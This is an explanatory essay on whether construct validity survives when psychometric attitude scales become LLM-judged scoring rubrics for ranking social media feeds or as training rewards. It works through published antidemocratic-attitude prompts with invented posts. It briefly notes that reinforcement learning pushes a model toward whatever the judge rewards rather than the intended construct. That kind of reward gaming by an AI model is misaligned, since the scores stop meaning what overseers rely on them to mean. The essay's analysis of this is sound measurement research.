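# Does construct validity survive when a psychometric scale becomes a reward rubric?

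## What psychologists mean by a valid scale, and what a reward rubric is

A psychometric scale is a set of questionnaire items whose combined answers are used to measure a construct, something nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, intelligence or hostility towards a political party. Psychologists gather evidence that the answers track the construct. Researchers now also rewrite the items as instructions for scoring texts, have a large language model apply them, and use the scores to order a social media feed or train another model.

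Partisan animosity, the dislike of people who support the other party, is one of eight survey outcomes in a large American experiment by Voelkel and colleagues (2024). It is measured with a "feeling thermometer," on which respondents rate how they feel about supporters of the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Other researchers later turned the eight outcomes into a rubric for ranking feeds. Their rubric replaces the thermometer with a line under which a language model decides, in substance, whether a post expresses dislike of opposing partisans. The two measures share little besides the label "partisan animosity." Respondents use the thermometer to report their own feelings, whereas the model uses the rubric line to score a post that a stranger wrote. Whether the evidence for the thermometer still supports claims made with the rubric line depends partly on what validity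 is, which psychologists have argued about since the 1950s.

### Items, scores and reliability

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Researchers infer the attribute from indicators. Each item on a scale is a question or statement with a fixed set of answers, and it supplies one indicator. The scale score is the sum or average of the answers, after the researcher reverses the scoring of any item where a higher answer indicates less of the attribute.

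A score has to be consistent, which psychologists call reliable, before it is worth asking what it means. Lin's (2027) review of psychological research with language models, *From Prompts to Constructs*, distinguishes several kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same people answer the same items again. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between differently worded versions of one instrument. Internal consistency is how closely the items for one construct rise and fall together. Where people assign the scores, agreement between raters matters too.

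The usual statistic for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose four people answer three items on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.5 |

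The item variances add up to 5.5, so α = 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or about 0.93. If the three items were uncorrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances and alpha would be 0.

An alpha of 0.93 is high, but it doesn't show what the items have in common. Three questions about enjoying loud arguments might have an equally high alpha. Cronbach and Meehl thought it unwise for test manuals to list such figures under "validity" without interpretation. Items should correlate strongly only if the theory of the trait implies that they should, and high internal consistency can even lower validity, for instance when every item measures the same narrow part of a broad construct.

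Alpha also describes a particular table of answers from particular people. When a judge (the language model that applies a rubric) scores posts, it produces a new table, with posts as rows and the judge's marks as cells, and the old alpha does not apply to it. Agreement between parallel forms matters more than it did for the questionnaire, because a judge may react to wording that a human reader would ignore. Lin cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which extra spaces, altered punctuation or a new order of examples changed a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Newer models may be steadier, and a developer can check by rewording the rubric and scoring the same posts again.

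### Kinds of validity evidence

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association that included Cronbach and Meehl sorted validity studies into four types. Content validity means that the items fairly sample the domain the tester cares about. Predictive validity is a correlation between the score and a later outcome, and concurrent validity is a correlation with an outcome recorded at about the same time. Both are called criterion validity because they compare the score with an outside outcome, the criterion. The committee introduced the fourth type, construct validity, for cases where no single outcome or list of content fully defines the attribute.

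Convergent evidence for a scale's validity is a strong correlation between its scores and other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation with measures of different constructs. For example, a scale of partisan animosity should correlate less with general irritability than with another scale of partisan animosity. A known-groups test checks whether scores separate groups already known to differ. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale of attitudes towards the church, which Thurstone and Chave tested by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Finding no difference would have counted heavily against the scale. Too little overlap between the two groups' scores would also have been suspicious, because some members are lukewarm about the church and some people who don't attend are not hostile to it.

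Face validity is the informal impression that an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. A rubric converted from a scale has it almost automatically, because its criteria use the construct's vocabulary.

### The nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl based their account of construct validity on the nomological network, their term for the system of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to things one can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from this network and checking whether the scores match them.

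Their worked example starts with a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone calls it a test of proneness to anxiety, other explanations matter, such as academic ambition. In further invented findings, the test correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Together, these findings fit anxiety well and ambition badly.

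The method works only among people who accept the same network. Cronbach and Meehl observe that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. Partisan animosity is prone to the same disagreement. Survey researchers treat it as a feeling, which a polite person may hide, but a rubric can be used to score only the hostility that appears in the text.

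Their paper explicitly requires any rescoring or new interpretative procedure for an existing instrument to be validated on fresh data, just as a new test would be. Converting a scale into a rubric is a much larger change than adopting a new scoring key, because it also removes the respondents. The theoretical half of the network still applies, and the developer can use it to predict which groups of texts should differ and which other scores should correlate with the rubric's. However, the results that confirmed such predictions for the questionnaire do not carry over to the rubric.

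Validity on this account comes in degrees, and Cronbach and Meehl show how one might bound it. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent (.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates .60 with laboratory problems that call for some creativity, then 36 per cent (.60²) is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. The true share would then lie between 36 and 84 per cent, and further studies would narrow the range.

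Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers carry out the validation programme set out in 1955, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. A developer who bases a reward rubric on a "validated" scale may be starting with less evidence of validity than the word suggests.

### Validity as a judgement about interpretation and use

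Four decades after Cronbach and Meehl, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) combined the separate types of validity into a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores and the actions based on them. Validity is a property of a score's meaning, not of the test itself, because scores depend on who responds and in what setting as much as on the items.

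Messick lists six aspects of validity evidence. The content aspect concerns whether the tasks are relevant to the construct and cover it. The substantive aspect concerns whether respondents use the mental processes that the theory assumes. The structural aspect concerns whether the scoring mirrors the structure of the construct, and the generalizability aspect concerns whether scores hold up across groups, settings, tasks and raters. The external aspect includes convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence, and the consequential aspect includes the effects of using the test. The American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which codifies current practice, lists five closely related sources of evidence: content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences.

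Turning a scale into a rubric weakens evidence about response processes more than any other kind of validity evidence. For the thermometer, this evidence concerns how a person consults a feeling and picks a number. That doesn't help establish how a model reads a post, which is the evidence a rubric needs.

Messick also names two ways a score can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the measure leaves out part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the construct affects the scores, as when a test of subject knowledge demands so much reading that weak readers score low even if they know the subject. A judge that gives higher scores to any angry post, whoever the anger is aimed at, also has this second fault. Messick's rules apply to such a judge as well as to questionnaires, because he counts any coding of observed regularities as a "score" and allows scores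 for objects and institutions as well as people.

For an applied use, he also asks for evidence that the score is relevant to the purpose and useful in the setting. Harm from a test counts against its validity only if one of the two faults above causes the harm. Under a *Standards* rule that the California State Personnel Board reproduces in its selection manual, anyone who uses a test in a way that nobody has validated must justify the new use, with new evidence if necessary.

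Michael Kane turned this outlook into a procedure, which he describes in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The tester writes out every inference leading from the observed performance to the conclusion or decision, and the assumptions behind each one. For Kane, an interpretation is valid when its proponents have stated it clearly and supported it with appropriate evidence, and not valid when it depends on doubtful assumptions.

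Interpreting a thermometer score means inferring that the number a respondent picks is reasonably stable and that it reflects how that person feels about the other party. A feed-ranking rubric might instead require inferring that the judge's mark matches what a careful human reader would say about the post, that the marks together reflect how much animosity the post expresses, and that showing people fewer such posts lowers their own animosity. Reading the score as a fact about the author adds another inference, from the post to the person who wrote it. The scale and the rubric share a definition of animosity but none of these inferences. On Messick's and Kane's accounts, validity therefore cannot pass automatically from scale to rubric, because it belongs to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, and the rubric does not share the scale's.

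### Validity as causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations are at best a sign of validity. Borsboom's 2003 doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, makes the argument at greater length. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, but an instrument that measures one does not measure the other. Height and weight correlate at about .80, but a bathroom scale does not measure height.

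The thesis criticizes the nomological network on similar grounds. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, then too many attributes fit the description, and psychology has no theories precise enough to single one out. The thesis also argues against treating validity as a property of interpretations. Borsboom invents a test whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130, and interprets its scores as measuring nothing. The evidence for that interpretation is excellent, even though the test is worthless.

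On this view, validity is again a property of the test. Giving the same questionnaire to the same kind of people for a new purpose leaves the causal path from attribute to answer intact, so the test is as valid as before, however unwise the purpose. Messick and Kane would want new evidence even then. Converting the scale into a rubric, however, replaces the instrument, so that causal path is lost. Borsboom points out that people mistake the factor behind a set of items for the items' common content. Content is a characteristic of the items, whereas the latent variable, the unobserved attribute behind the answers, is a characteristic of the people who respond. A rubric keeps the scale's content but no longer has those people responding to it.

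Anyone who claims that an attribute causes the rubric's scores therefore has to specify that attribute anew. It could be the animosity that the post expresses, which affects the score directly because different words produce different marks. It could also be the author's own feeling, but that link is indirect and unreliable, since people quote opponents, write sarcastically, post for pay, or keep quiet. The 2004 paper's advice applies in both cases. Validators should study how the attribute affects the score, and spend less effort on its correlations with other attributes.

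The thesis concedes that the existence and causal role of an attribute are hard to prove or refute, so in practice a developer will end up collecting much of the evidence that Messick asks for. The accounts differ over more modest claims. Suppose a platform says that it does not care what its score measures, only that ranking by it makes users less hostile. Messick and Kane would treat the ranking as a use to be validated, with the effect on users as part of the evidence. Borsboom would treat the platform's claim as one about usefulness rather than validity.

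Lin makes a related distinction for language models. Researchers who use a model to code text mainly have to show that it is accurate against a given standard, robust to changes of prompt, and calibrated. If they build a psychological instrument from its outputs, they must also show internal consistency and the expected pattern of correlations with other measures. A converted rubric that keeps the construct's name is hard to treat as only text coding.

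### From rubric to reward

In machine learning a rubric is a written set of scoring rules for texts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, put its appeal down partly to legibility. The older method scores a text with one opaque number learned from human preferences, whereas with a rubric anyone can read what earns the points and adjust it. The arithmetic is simple. In the notation of Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, lightly adapted, the score of a text is

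S(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · judge(x, rₖ, y)

where x is the prompt, y the text written in response, rₖ the k-th rubric line and wₖ its weight. For each line the judge returns 1 if the text satisfies it and 0 if not. The weights sum to 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Shan and Shao's general form also allows graded marks. In a feed there is often no prompt, and x is then empty or holds context such as the thread above a post. The number that a ranking or training procedure tries to raise is called the reward. For a rubric of undesirable attitudes, that means S with its sign reversed.

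Suppose a rubric has three lines with made-up weights: dislike of opposing partisans (0.5), support for political violence (0.3) and opposition to bipartisan cooperation (0.2). A post that only sneers at the other party scores 0.5. A post that calmly recommends violence and rejects all compromise, without expressing any dislike, also scores 0.5 (0.3 + 0.2). Messick noticed the same property in an algebra placement test that Kane had analysed. In a cumulative total, strength on some skills makes up for weakness on others, and nobody had checked whether it should.

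A sum of this kind may not be a measurement. Borsboom gives the example of socio-economic status, a weighted sum of salary, education and neighbourhood. He calls it an index because the sum creates the attribute, and its ingredients are chosen by convention and for usefulness. Questionnaires also add up their items, so the formula alone does not show whether a rubric is a measurement or an index. That depends on whether a single attribute of the text produces the marks on the rubric's different lines, or the developer has merely grouped the lines together.

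How S is used depends on the application. In ranking, the judge scores posts that already exist, and the platform sorts them by S alone or combines S with other signals. A wrong score puts a post in the wrong place but doesn't change its text. If the platform sorts by S alone, any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores gives the same feed.

In training, the score changes what gets written. Yu and colleagues have their model produce eight answers to each question. The judge's rubric score is one part of the reward for each answer, and the procedure then compares every reward with the average of its group:

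advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. An update makes answers like the first more probable and answers like the last less probable, while a penalty term keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. The updated model then generates the next batch. Because the advantages depend on the distances between scores as well as their order, the procedure treats the gap between 0.8 and 0.5 as equal to the gap between 0.5 and 0.2. Few attitude scales come with evidence that equal gaps in score reflect equal differences in attitude, even when they are used on people.

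A rubric line that all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, adds nothing to these differences. Yu and colleagues delete such lines during training, and have a model write harder ones and set new weights. By Cronbach and Meehl's rule, every such revision is a new test that needs fresh data. A converted rubric can keep its lines fixed, but the texts it scores will still shift during training, because each update moves the model towards whatever the judge rewards, whether or not that is the construct. Evidence that the judge marks human posts correctly covers only the ranking of human posts. The judge also has to be right about the trained model's texts, which were not in any validation sample.

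## How a survey scale becomes a scoring rubric, step by step

The rubric that replaces the feeling thermometer with a line about posts comes from Jia, Lam and colleagues' *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023). They turned eight survey outcomes into instructions for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so that a platform could move harmful political posts down a feed. They call the result a societal objective function, a social-science construct rewritten as a quantity for an algorithm to raise or lower. They published all eight prompts in full, so anyone can check how they changed the scale.

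*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by an overlapping team (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues), presents this conversion as an example of a general method. The developer picks a construct that captures some value, translates it into an automated model, tests the model against human annotations, and builds it into the feed. Very little of the survey's wording reaches the prompts, so the paper overstates the connection when it says that the original survey questions "turn into a prompt".

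### The eight attitudes and their survey questions

The questions come from the large 2024 experiment that Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu report with dozens of co-authors in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They tried out short treatments, such as videos and quizzes, on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans and recorded eight outcomes, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Here is one question for each outcome, in paraphrase:

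| Attitude | Example of what respondents answered |
|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | How cold or warm they feel towards the other party's supporters |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Whether their own party should refuse to accept elections it loses |
| Support for partisan violence | How justified violence by their own side would be if the other party won more races next time |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | How they would vote if their party's candidate called for rejecting lost elections |
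| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | How much they want elected Democrats and Republicans to work together (reverse-scored) |
| Social distrust | Whether most people can be trusted, or one has to be careful |
| Social distance | How comfortable they are with close friends from the other party (reverse-scored) |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Whether the other party's president won office lawfully (Biden in 2020 or Trump in 2016) |

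Jia and colleagues print a similar table with three of the questions in the wrong rows. They put the question about trust beside opposition to bipartisan cooperation, the question about friends beside social distrust, and the question about representatives working together beside social distance. The error doesn't affect the prompts, because they contain definitions and scoring factors but no survey questions.

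Some features of the survey have no counterpart in a post. Every respondent is asked about violence, but most posts don't touch on it. The survey software also fills in the party names to suit each respondent, so "the other party" always has a definite meaning. To measure partisan animosity, Voelkel and colleagues gave each participant 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party, and averaged the result with the thermometer rating. Participants who received no treatment gave away 17.6 cents on average. A post contains no equivalent of this task, so the rubric omits the behavioural half of the measure.

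The definitions also shifted a little. Jia and colleagues, who worked from a 2023 preprint, define support for undemocratic practices as "willingness to forgo democratic principles for partisan gain". The version in *Science* defines it more specifically as support for actions by one's own side that violate electoral fairness, checks and balances, or civil liberties. A coder could check a text against that list more easily than against "democratic principles". The published definition of support for undemocratic candidates is about willingness to vote for them, which makes sense for a respondent but not for a post.

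Jia and colleagues chose this measure partly because Voelkel and colleagues had tried it on a large sample. In that experiment, 23 of the 25 treatments lowered partisan animosity, which shows that the answers can change. But the experiment was designed to compare treatments, and all its evidence is about people answering questions.

### From respondents to coders

Jia and colleagues collected 10,000 political posts from January 2023 from the public Facebook pages of politicians, candidates, parties, government bodies and political organizations. They sampled 405 of these posts across levels of engagement. Two members of the team rated each post on each attitude, giving 1 for no presence, 2 for some presence and 3 for strong presence. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24, and a higher total means a more antidemocratic post.

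They acknowledged that the main difficulty was using a survey that evaluates people to evaluate posts, so they decided to rate how far a post would promote each attitude in its audience. Survey respondents report what they currently feel or believe, but a coder has to predict how a post will affect its readers, and the codebook doesn't specify who those readers are. If a Democratic politician mocks Republicans, Democratic readers may come to dislike Republicans more, Republican readers may come to dislike Democrats more, and some Democrats may just be embarrassed. The survey didn't have this problem because it recorded each respondent's party.

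*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) proposes four checks for researchers who want to use a model's annotations in place of survey answers. One is whether the text measure and the survey refer to the same underlying quantity. Here they don't, because the survey measures an attitude somebody holds, while the rubric scores a predicted effect on somebody else. The paper's researchers had a Qwen model score consultation submissions from 0 to 5 on matters such as concern about safety. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement) of at least 0.994, but this didn't establish what the scores measured. The researchers expect mismatches especially where an institution has its own habits of writing. Politicians' Facebook pages are probably an example, since gushing gratitude is normal there and is weak evidence of anyone's attitude to democracy.

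The lowest score on the response scale also changes meaning. A survey respondent who answers 0 on partisan violence has considered violence and rejected it. A rating of 1 under the codebook means only that the coder found no evidence of the attitude. A post condemning political violence therefore gets the same rating as a post about road repairs, and the survey's distinction between opposition and indifference is lost.

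The coders also needed visible signs of each attitude. They took definitions from the literature and added factors they noticed while developing the coding scheme. For partisan animosity, they settled on partisan name-calling and "emotion or exaggeration". A post with neither scores 1, with one scores 2, and with both scores 3. Neither factor includes dislike of opposing partisans, which is the definition of partisan animosity. Name-calling is at least a fair sign of that dislike. Emotion is a much weaker sign, although it may have accompanied hostility often enough in these posts to look useful.

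### From codebook to prompt

Jia and colleagues then rewrote the coding scheme as eight prompts, one per attitude. Each prompt names and defines the attitude, lists the factors, and states which combination of factors earns a 1, 2 or 3. They used 205 of the posts to revise the prompts' wording and kept the other 200 for testing. They gave GPT-4 no worked examples and set its temperature, which controls how much repeated answers vary, to 0.7.

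The judge gives its rating before its reason, so the written reason can't have guided the rating and is poor evidence of how the judge arrived at it.

| Rubric line | Factors listed in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Undemocratic practices | Support for such practices; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Partisan violence | Support for such violence; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
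| Undemocratic candidates | Support for such candidates; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
| Social distrust | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
| Social distance | Terms that increase distrust, distance, hate and the like; emotion or exaggeration; events that damage communities, such as a mass shooting |
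| Biased evaluation of facts | One-sided facts, or a political stance on a controversial issue; emotion or exaggeration |

Emotion or exaggeration is a factor in all eight lines. Opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust have the same factors and scoring rules, so a judge that goes by the factors has to give a post the same score on both. None of the factors for opposition to bipartisanship mentions cooperation between parties, which appears only in the definition at the top of the prompt.

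The rubric's line for undemocratic practices keeps the most from the survey. Jia and colleagues surveyed their own participants using four statements adapted from the megastudy, about closing polling stations in the other party's areas, ignoring court rulings, prosecuting journalists, and refusing to accept lost elections. The prompt gives examples of the same four topics, namely reducing polling stations, attacking the judiciary, undermining the press, and challenging election results. It adds encouraging political violence, which also has its own line elsewhere in the rubric.

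The question changes again in the prompts. The coders were supposed to rate what a post would promote in its audience, but Jia and colleagues ask GPT-4 to rate "the following message's" support for violence, or its distrust, which reads like a question about what the message expresses. Traces of the audience question remain. News of a mass shooting doesn't express a wish to avoid people from the other party, so it belongs under social distance only if the reasoning is that such news may make readers more wary of others.

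| | Survey | Codebook | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | A person | A post | A post |
| Question | What do you feel, believe or prefer? | How far would this post promote the attitude in its audience? | How much of the attitude is in this message? |
| Who answers | The person being measured | Two researchers | GPT-4 |
| Possible answers | 0 to 100 | 1 to 3 per attitude, 8 to 24 in total | 1 to 3 per attitude, 8 to 24 in total |

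*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that giving a validated scale to a language model requires evidence that the construct means something in that new context, and that rewording the items does not provide this evidence. The same applies to posts. Distrust of people in general is a clear enough idea when it describes a person, but for a post it could mean that the author sounds distrustful, that the post gives reasons for distrust, or that readers will become more distrustful. Jia and colleagues would need to choose one of these meanings before anyone could say whether name-calling is a good sign of it.

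### Posts that the rules leave without a score

A post's three yes-or-no factors can combine in eight ways. The printed rules for undemocratic practices and partisan violence cover only five. The rule for undemocratic candidates is worded differently and, on its plainest reading, covers three.

| Support for the practice, violence or candidate | Name-calling | Emotion | Score for practices or violence | Score for candidates |
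|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 | None |
| No | No | Yes | 2 | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | None |
| Yes | No | No | None | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | None |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |

On the lines for undemocratic practices and violence, the rubric leaves scores undefined only for posts that support them. Such a post has a defined score only if it is also abusive and emotional. A post on any subject that is emotional but neither supportive nor abusive scores 2, which the codebook defines as some support for undemocratic practices.

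This looks like a drafting mistake. Under the rule for candidates, calm support gets a 2, and the team probably intended the same for practices and violence. The human coders don't seem to have followed the printed rule. On undemocratic practices, they gave a 1 to 99 per cent of the test posts. Under the printed rule, that would mean almost no post contained any name-calling or emotion, yet the coders' ratings varied more on partisan animosity, which depends only on those two factors. They probably just judged whether a post supported an undemocratic practice, while GPT-4 had only the written rule to follow.

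### Two posts scored by the written rules

In the first of two invented posts, a candidate thanks campaign volunteers: "You are the most incredible people on the planet! I'm in tears. Thank you, thank you, thank you!" The post contains no hostility and no position on any issue.

The other is calm: "Governors from our party should disregard adverse rulings by judges whom the other side appointed. State agencies can carry on as before." This is close to one of the four survey statements on undemocratic practices. Strongly agreeing with that statement would give a respondent a score near 100 on it.

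| Rubric line | Thank-you post | Court-rulings post |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 2 | 1 |
| Undemocratic practices | 2 | 1 or 2 (no rule applies) |
| Partisan violence | 2 | 1 |
| Undemocratic candidates | 1 or 2 (no rule applies) | 1 or 2 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 2 | 1 |
| Social distrust | 2 | 1 |
| Social distance | 1 or 2 (no rule applies) | 1 |
| Biased evaluation of facts | 2 | 2 |
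| **Total** | **14 to 16** | **9 to 11** |

Where no rule applies, the judge has to choose between 1 and 2 on its own, since a 3 requires every factor listed on that line of the rubric. For undemocratic candidates, the court-rulings post gets a 2 if the judge reads it as supporting the governors, and a 1 if the judge doesn't count sitting governors as candidates. The post gets a 2 for biased evaluation because it takes a political stance on a controversial issue.

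So the thank-you post scores 3 to 7 points more antidemocratic than the call to defy the courts. A feed that put the highest totals at the bottom would show that call above the thank-you post.

These totals come from applying the rules literally, not from GPT-4's actual output. GPT-4 might sensibly have followed the definition at the top of each prompt instead, giving the thank-you post a 1 for partisan violence and the court-rulings post a 3 for undemocratic practices. But then the good scores would depend on the judge disregarding its instructions, and a newer model that follows instructions more closely could do worse.

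### Construct-irrelevant variance and missing content

The thank-you post illustrates construct-irrelevant variance. It scores 6 to 8 points above the minimum of 8, all because of its emotion. The scale spans 16 points, so emotional tone alone can raise a post's score by three-eighths to half of the range.

If no post in a feed expresses any of the eight attitudes, and half the posts are flat in tone and half are excited, the flat posts score 8 and the excited ones at least 14. If the excited posts score exactly 14, the totals have a mean of 11 and a variance of 9. All of that variance is irrelevant to the construct, so a platform that sorted the feed by these totals would be ranking posts by how excited they sound.

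The survey question on politicized facts tests whether respondents accept facts that favour the other side. Under the matching rubric line, taking a political stance on a controversial issue is enough for a 2, so an accurate, courteous argument for a gun law would get a 2.

One could reasonably defend the emotion factor if the score is meant to predict what a post does to its readers. An angry post could plausibly make people angrier at their opponents than a dry one, so emotional language may be relevant as a cause of animosity in readers rather than as a sign of animosity in the post. But this defence covers only some emotions. Gratitude to volunteers is unlikely to cause hostility, and even less likely to cause support for violence. The defence also needs evidence from readers that the factor itself has this effect, which a definition can't supply.

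A narrower factor that ties emotion to a target would avoid much of the trouble. In *Measuring Social Media Polarization Using Large Language Models and Heuristic Rules* (2026), the model has to look for deeply negative emotions or attitudes aimed specifically at people who hold opposing views on the topic. The thank-you post contains none. Other choices in that scoring scheme are debatable. For example, two people from opposing camps receive 4 points if they disagree politely and 0 if they agree.

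The court-rulings post shows the opposite fault, construct underrepresentation. The rubric barely registers calm support for an undemocratic practice, even though such support is part of the construct. The survey scale does capture it, because respondents express support by choosing a number, without insulting anyone.

Other lines also miss polite expressions of the attitudes they are meant to score. The sentence "Our representatives should decline to work with the other party on any bill" clearly opposes bipartisan cooperation, but it gets a 1 on that line because it contains no name-calling, no terms that reduce trust and no emotion. Someone who writes "I don't like Republicans" in an even tone likewise gets a 1 for partisan animosity. Jia and colleagues use one prompt per attitude, so no other prompt can catch what the factors leave out. The 2025 workflow paper recommends several prompts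 that together sample every facet of a construct.

The two faults make each other worse. Heated posts gain points for their tone while calm ones lose points they should have had, so the total measures antidemocratic attitudes less and something like rudeness and excitement more. These rules would also favour a lawyer who recommends something alarming in measured prose over a harmless enthusiast.

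### The authors' defence and a later version

Jia and colleagues expect later research to refine the codebook and state that their work "is not dependent on the exact operationalization". They say that the measure of antidemocratic attitudes is imperfect and that others might matter too, but that drawing on social science is more productive than starting from nothing. They also acknowledge that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and that a ranking of this kind might handle posts that express it badly.

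This is a fair defence of the general method. They set out to show that a working feed could be built around a social science construct, and a rough codebook is good enough for that. They ran an experiment to test the separate question of whether their feeds changed readers' attitudes.

Jia and colleagues describe their method as translating "established and vetted" constructs. But if the rubric's exact wording can change, so can what it measures, and the survey evidence can't establish what the score means for every version. Bernstein and colleagues concede that turning a value into something measurable always leaves a gap between the two, which an algorithm may exploit. A writer who wants a better score can easily exploit it here by keeping the message and removing the exclamation marks.

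Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked on the earlier study, kept the eight attitudes but changed the scoring in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each post expressed each attitude, yes or no, and dropped the separate factors for name-calling and emotion. Each post received a score from 0 to 8 for the number of attitudes it expressed, and they classified posts scoring four or more as antidemocratic.

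This fixes much of what was wrong. Every line now has a possible answer for every post. Opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust have separate questions, and the thank-you post should score 0 or close to it. Every prompt also asks what a message expresses, which a reader can check against the text.

Some problems remain. The prompt for social distance still mentions terms that increase insecurity or hate, and the one for biased evaluation still mentions taking a political stance. Piccardi and colleagues' software also recorded an attitude as absent if OpenAI's service took longer than eight seconds to reply, so a slow connection could lower a post's score and add irrelevant variance.

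The system would still leave the calm post about court rulings where it was in the feed. The post should get a yes for undemocratic practices, and perhaps for undemocratic candidates and biased evaluation, but that is at most three, one short of the threshold. To change this, a developer would have to give a yes for undemocratic practices more weight than a yes for distrust, and would then need to explain how the eight attitudes combine in a post.

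## Whether the subscales still belong together when texts are scored

Adding up the eight marks gives a meaningful total only if the eight attitudes have something in common, or if whoever adds them up can defend the weights. Psychologists use correlations to look for that common element. They divide many questionnaires into subscales, groups of items that each cover one part of a construct, and expect people who score high on one subscale to score high on the others. When a questionnaire is converted into a rubric, the subscales become rubric lines and the total is usually kept. But the rubric is used to score posts, and scores for posts can correlate differently from scores for the people who write them.

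### Correlations between people and between posts

Suppose four people write ten short posts each, and a judge scores each post for dislike of the other party and for distrust of people in general.

| Person | Only dislike | Only distrust | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| All posts | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

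Across the four people, the two counts rise together perfectly, so their correlation is 1. Across the forty posts, the correlation is negative. For yes-or-no marks,

r = (both × neither − only dislike × only distrust) / √(dislike × no dislike × distrust × no distrust)

which here is (0 × 20 − 10 × 10) / √(10 × 30 × 10 × 30), or about −0.33. The people who dislike their opponents most also distrust everyone most, but they fit only one complaint into each post.

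Scoring texts can also make unrelated subscales correlate. Suppose four people's survey answers on undemocratic practices and on partisan violence are uncorrelated. Each person shares ten posts, two of them about a riot at a vote count. If the judge marks yes on both rubric lines for the riot posts and no on both for the rest, the marks correlate at 1 across the forty posts because of a single news event, whatever the four people think.

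Statisticians call this a difference in the level of analysis. Both correlations are correct, but they measure different things. A platform that ranks single posts needs to know how the marks combine within posts. A researcher who wants to describe authors could average each author's marks first, which might give a pattern closer to the survey's.

The usual way to check whether several indicators share a source is factor analysis. A factor here is an unobserved variable behind the marks, which is a different use of the word from the "factors" listed in the rubric's prompts. With one factor θ and standardized marks, the model is

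xⱼ = λⱼθ + eⱼ

where λⱼ, the loading, is how strongly line j depends on the factor, and eⱼ is whatever affects that line alone. The model implies that any two lines correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. If the lines instead form two blocks, with high correlations inside each block and almost none between them, one factor cannot reproduce the pattern and a single total mixes two things. Factor analysis doesn't identify the factor, though. A judge that says yes to every line whenever a post sounds angry would also produce one tidy factor.

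Psychologists then test measurement invariance, which means that an instrument relates to its construct in the same way in different groups. They usually check in steps whether the same items cluster together in each group, whether the loadings are equal, and whether people with the same level of the attitude give the same average answer to each item. If the last condition fails, a difference between group averages may come from the instrument.

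The later version of Piccardi and colleagues' rubric, which asks for a yes or no on each attitude, flagged 34.25 per cent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 28.54 per cent of those in Democrats' feeds. The gap may be real, but it could also arise if GPT-3.5 detects one side's insults more readily than the other's. An invariance test on the two sets of posts would help distinguish these explanations.

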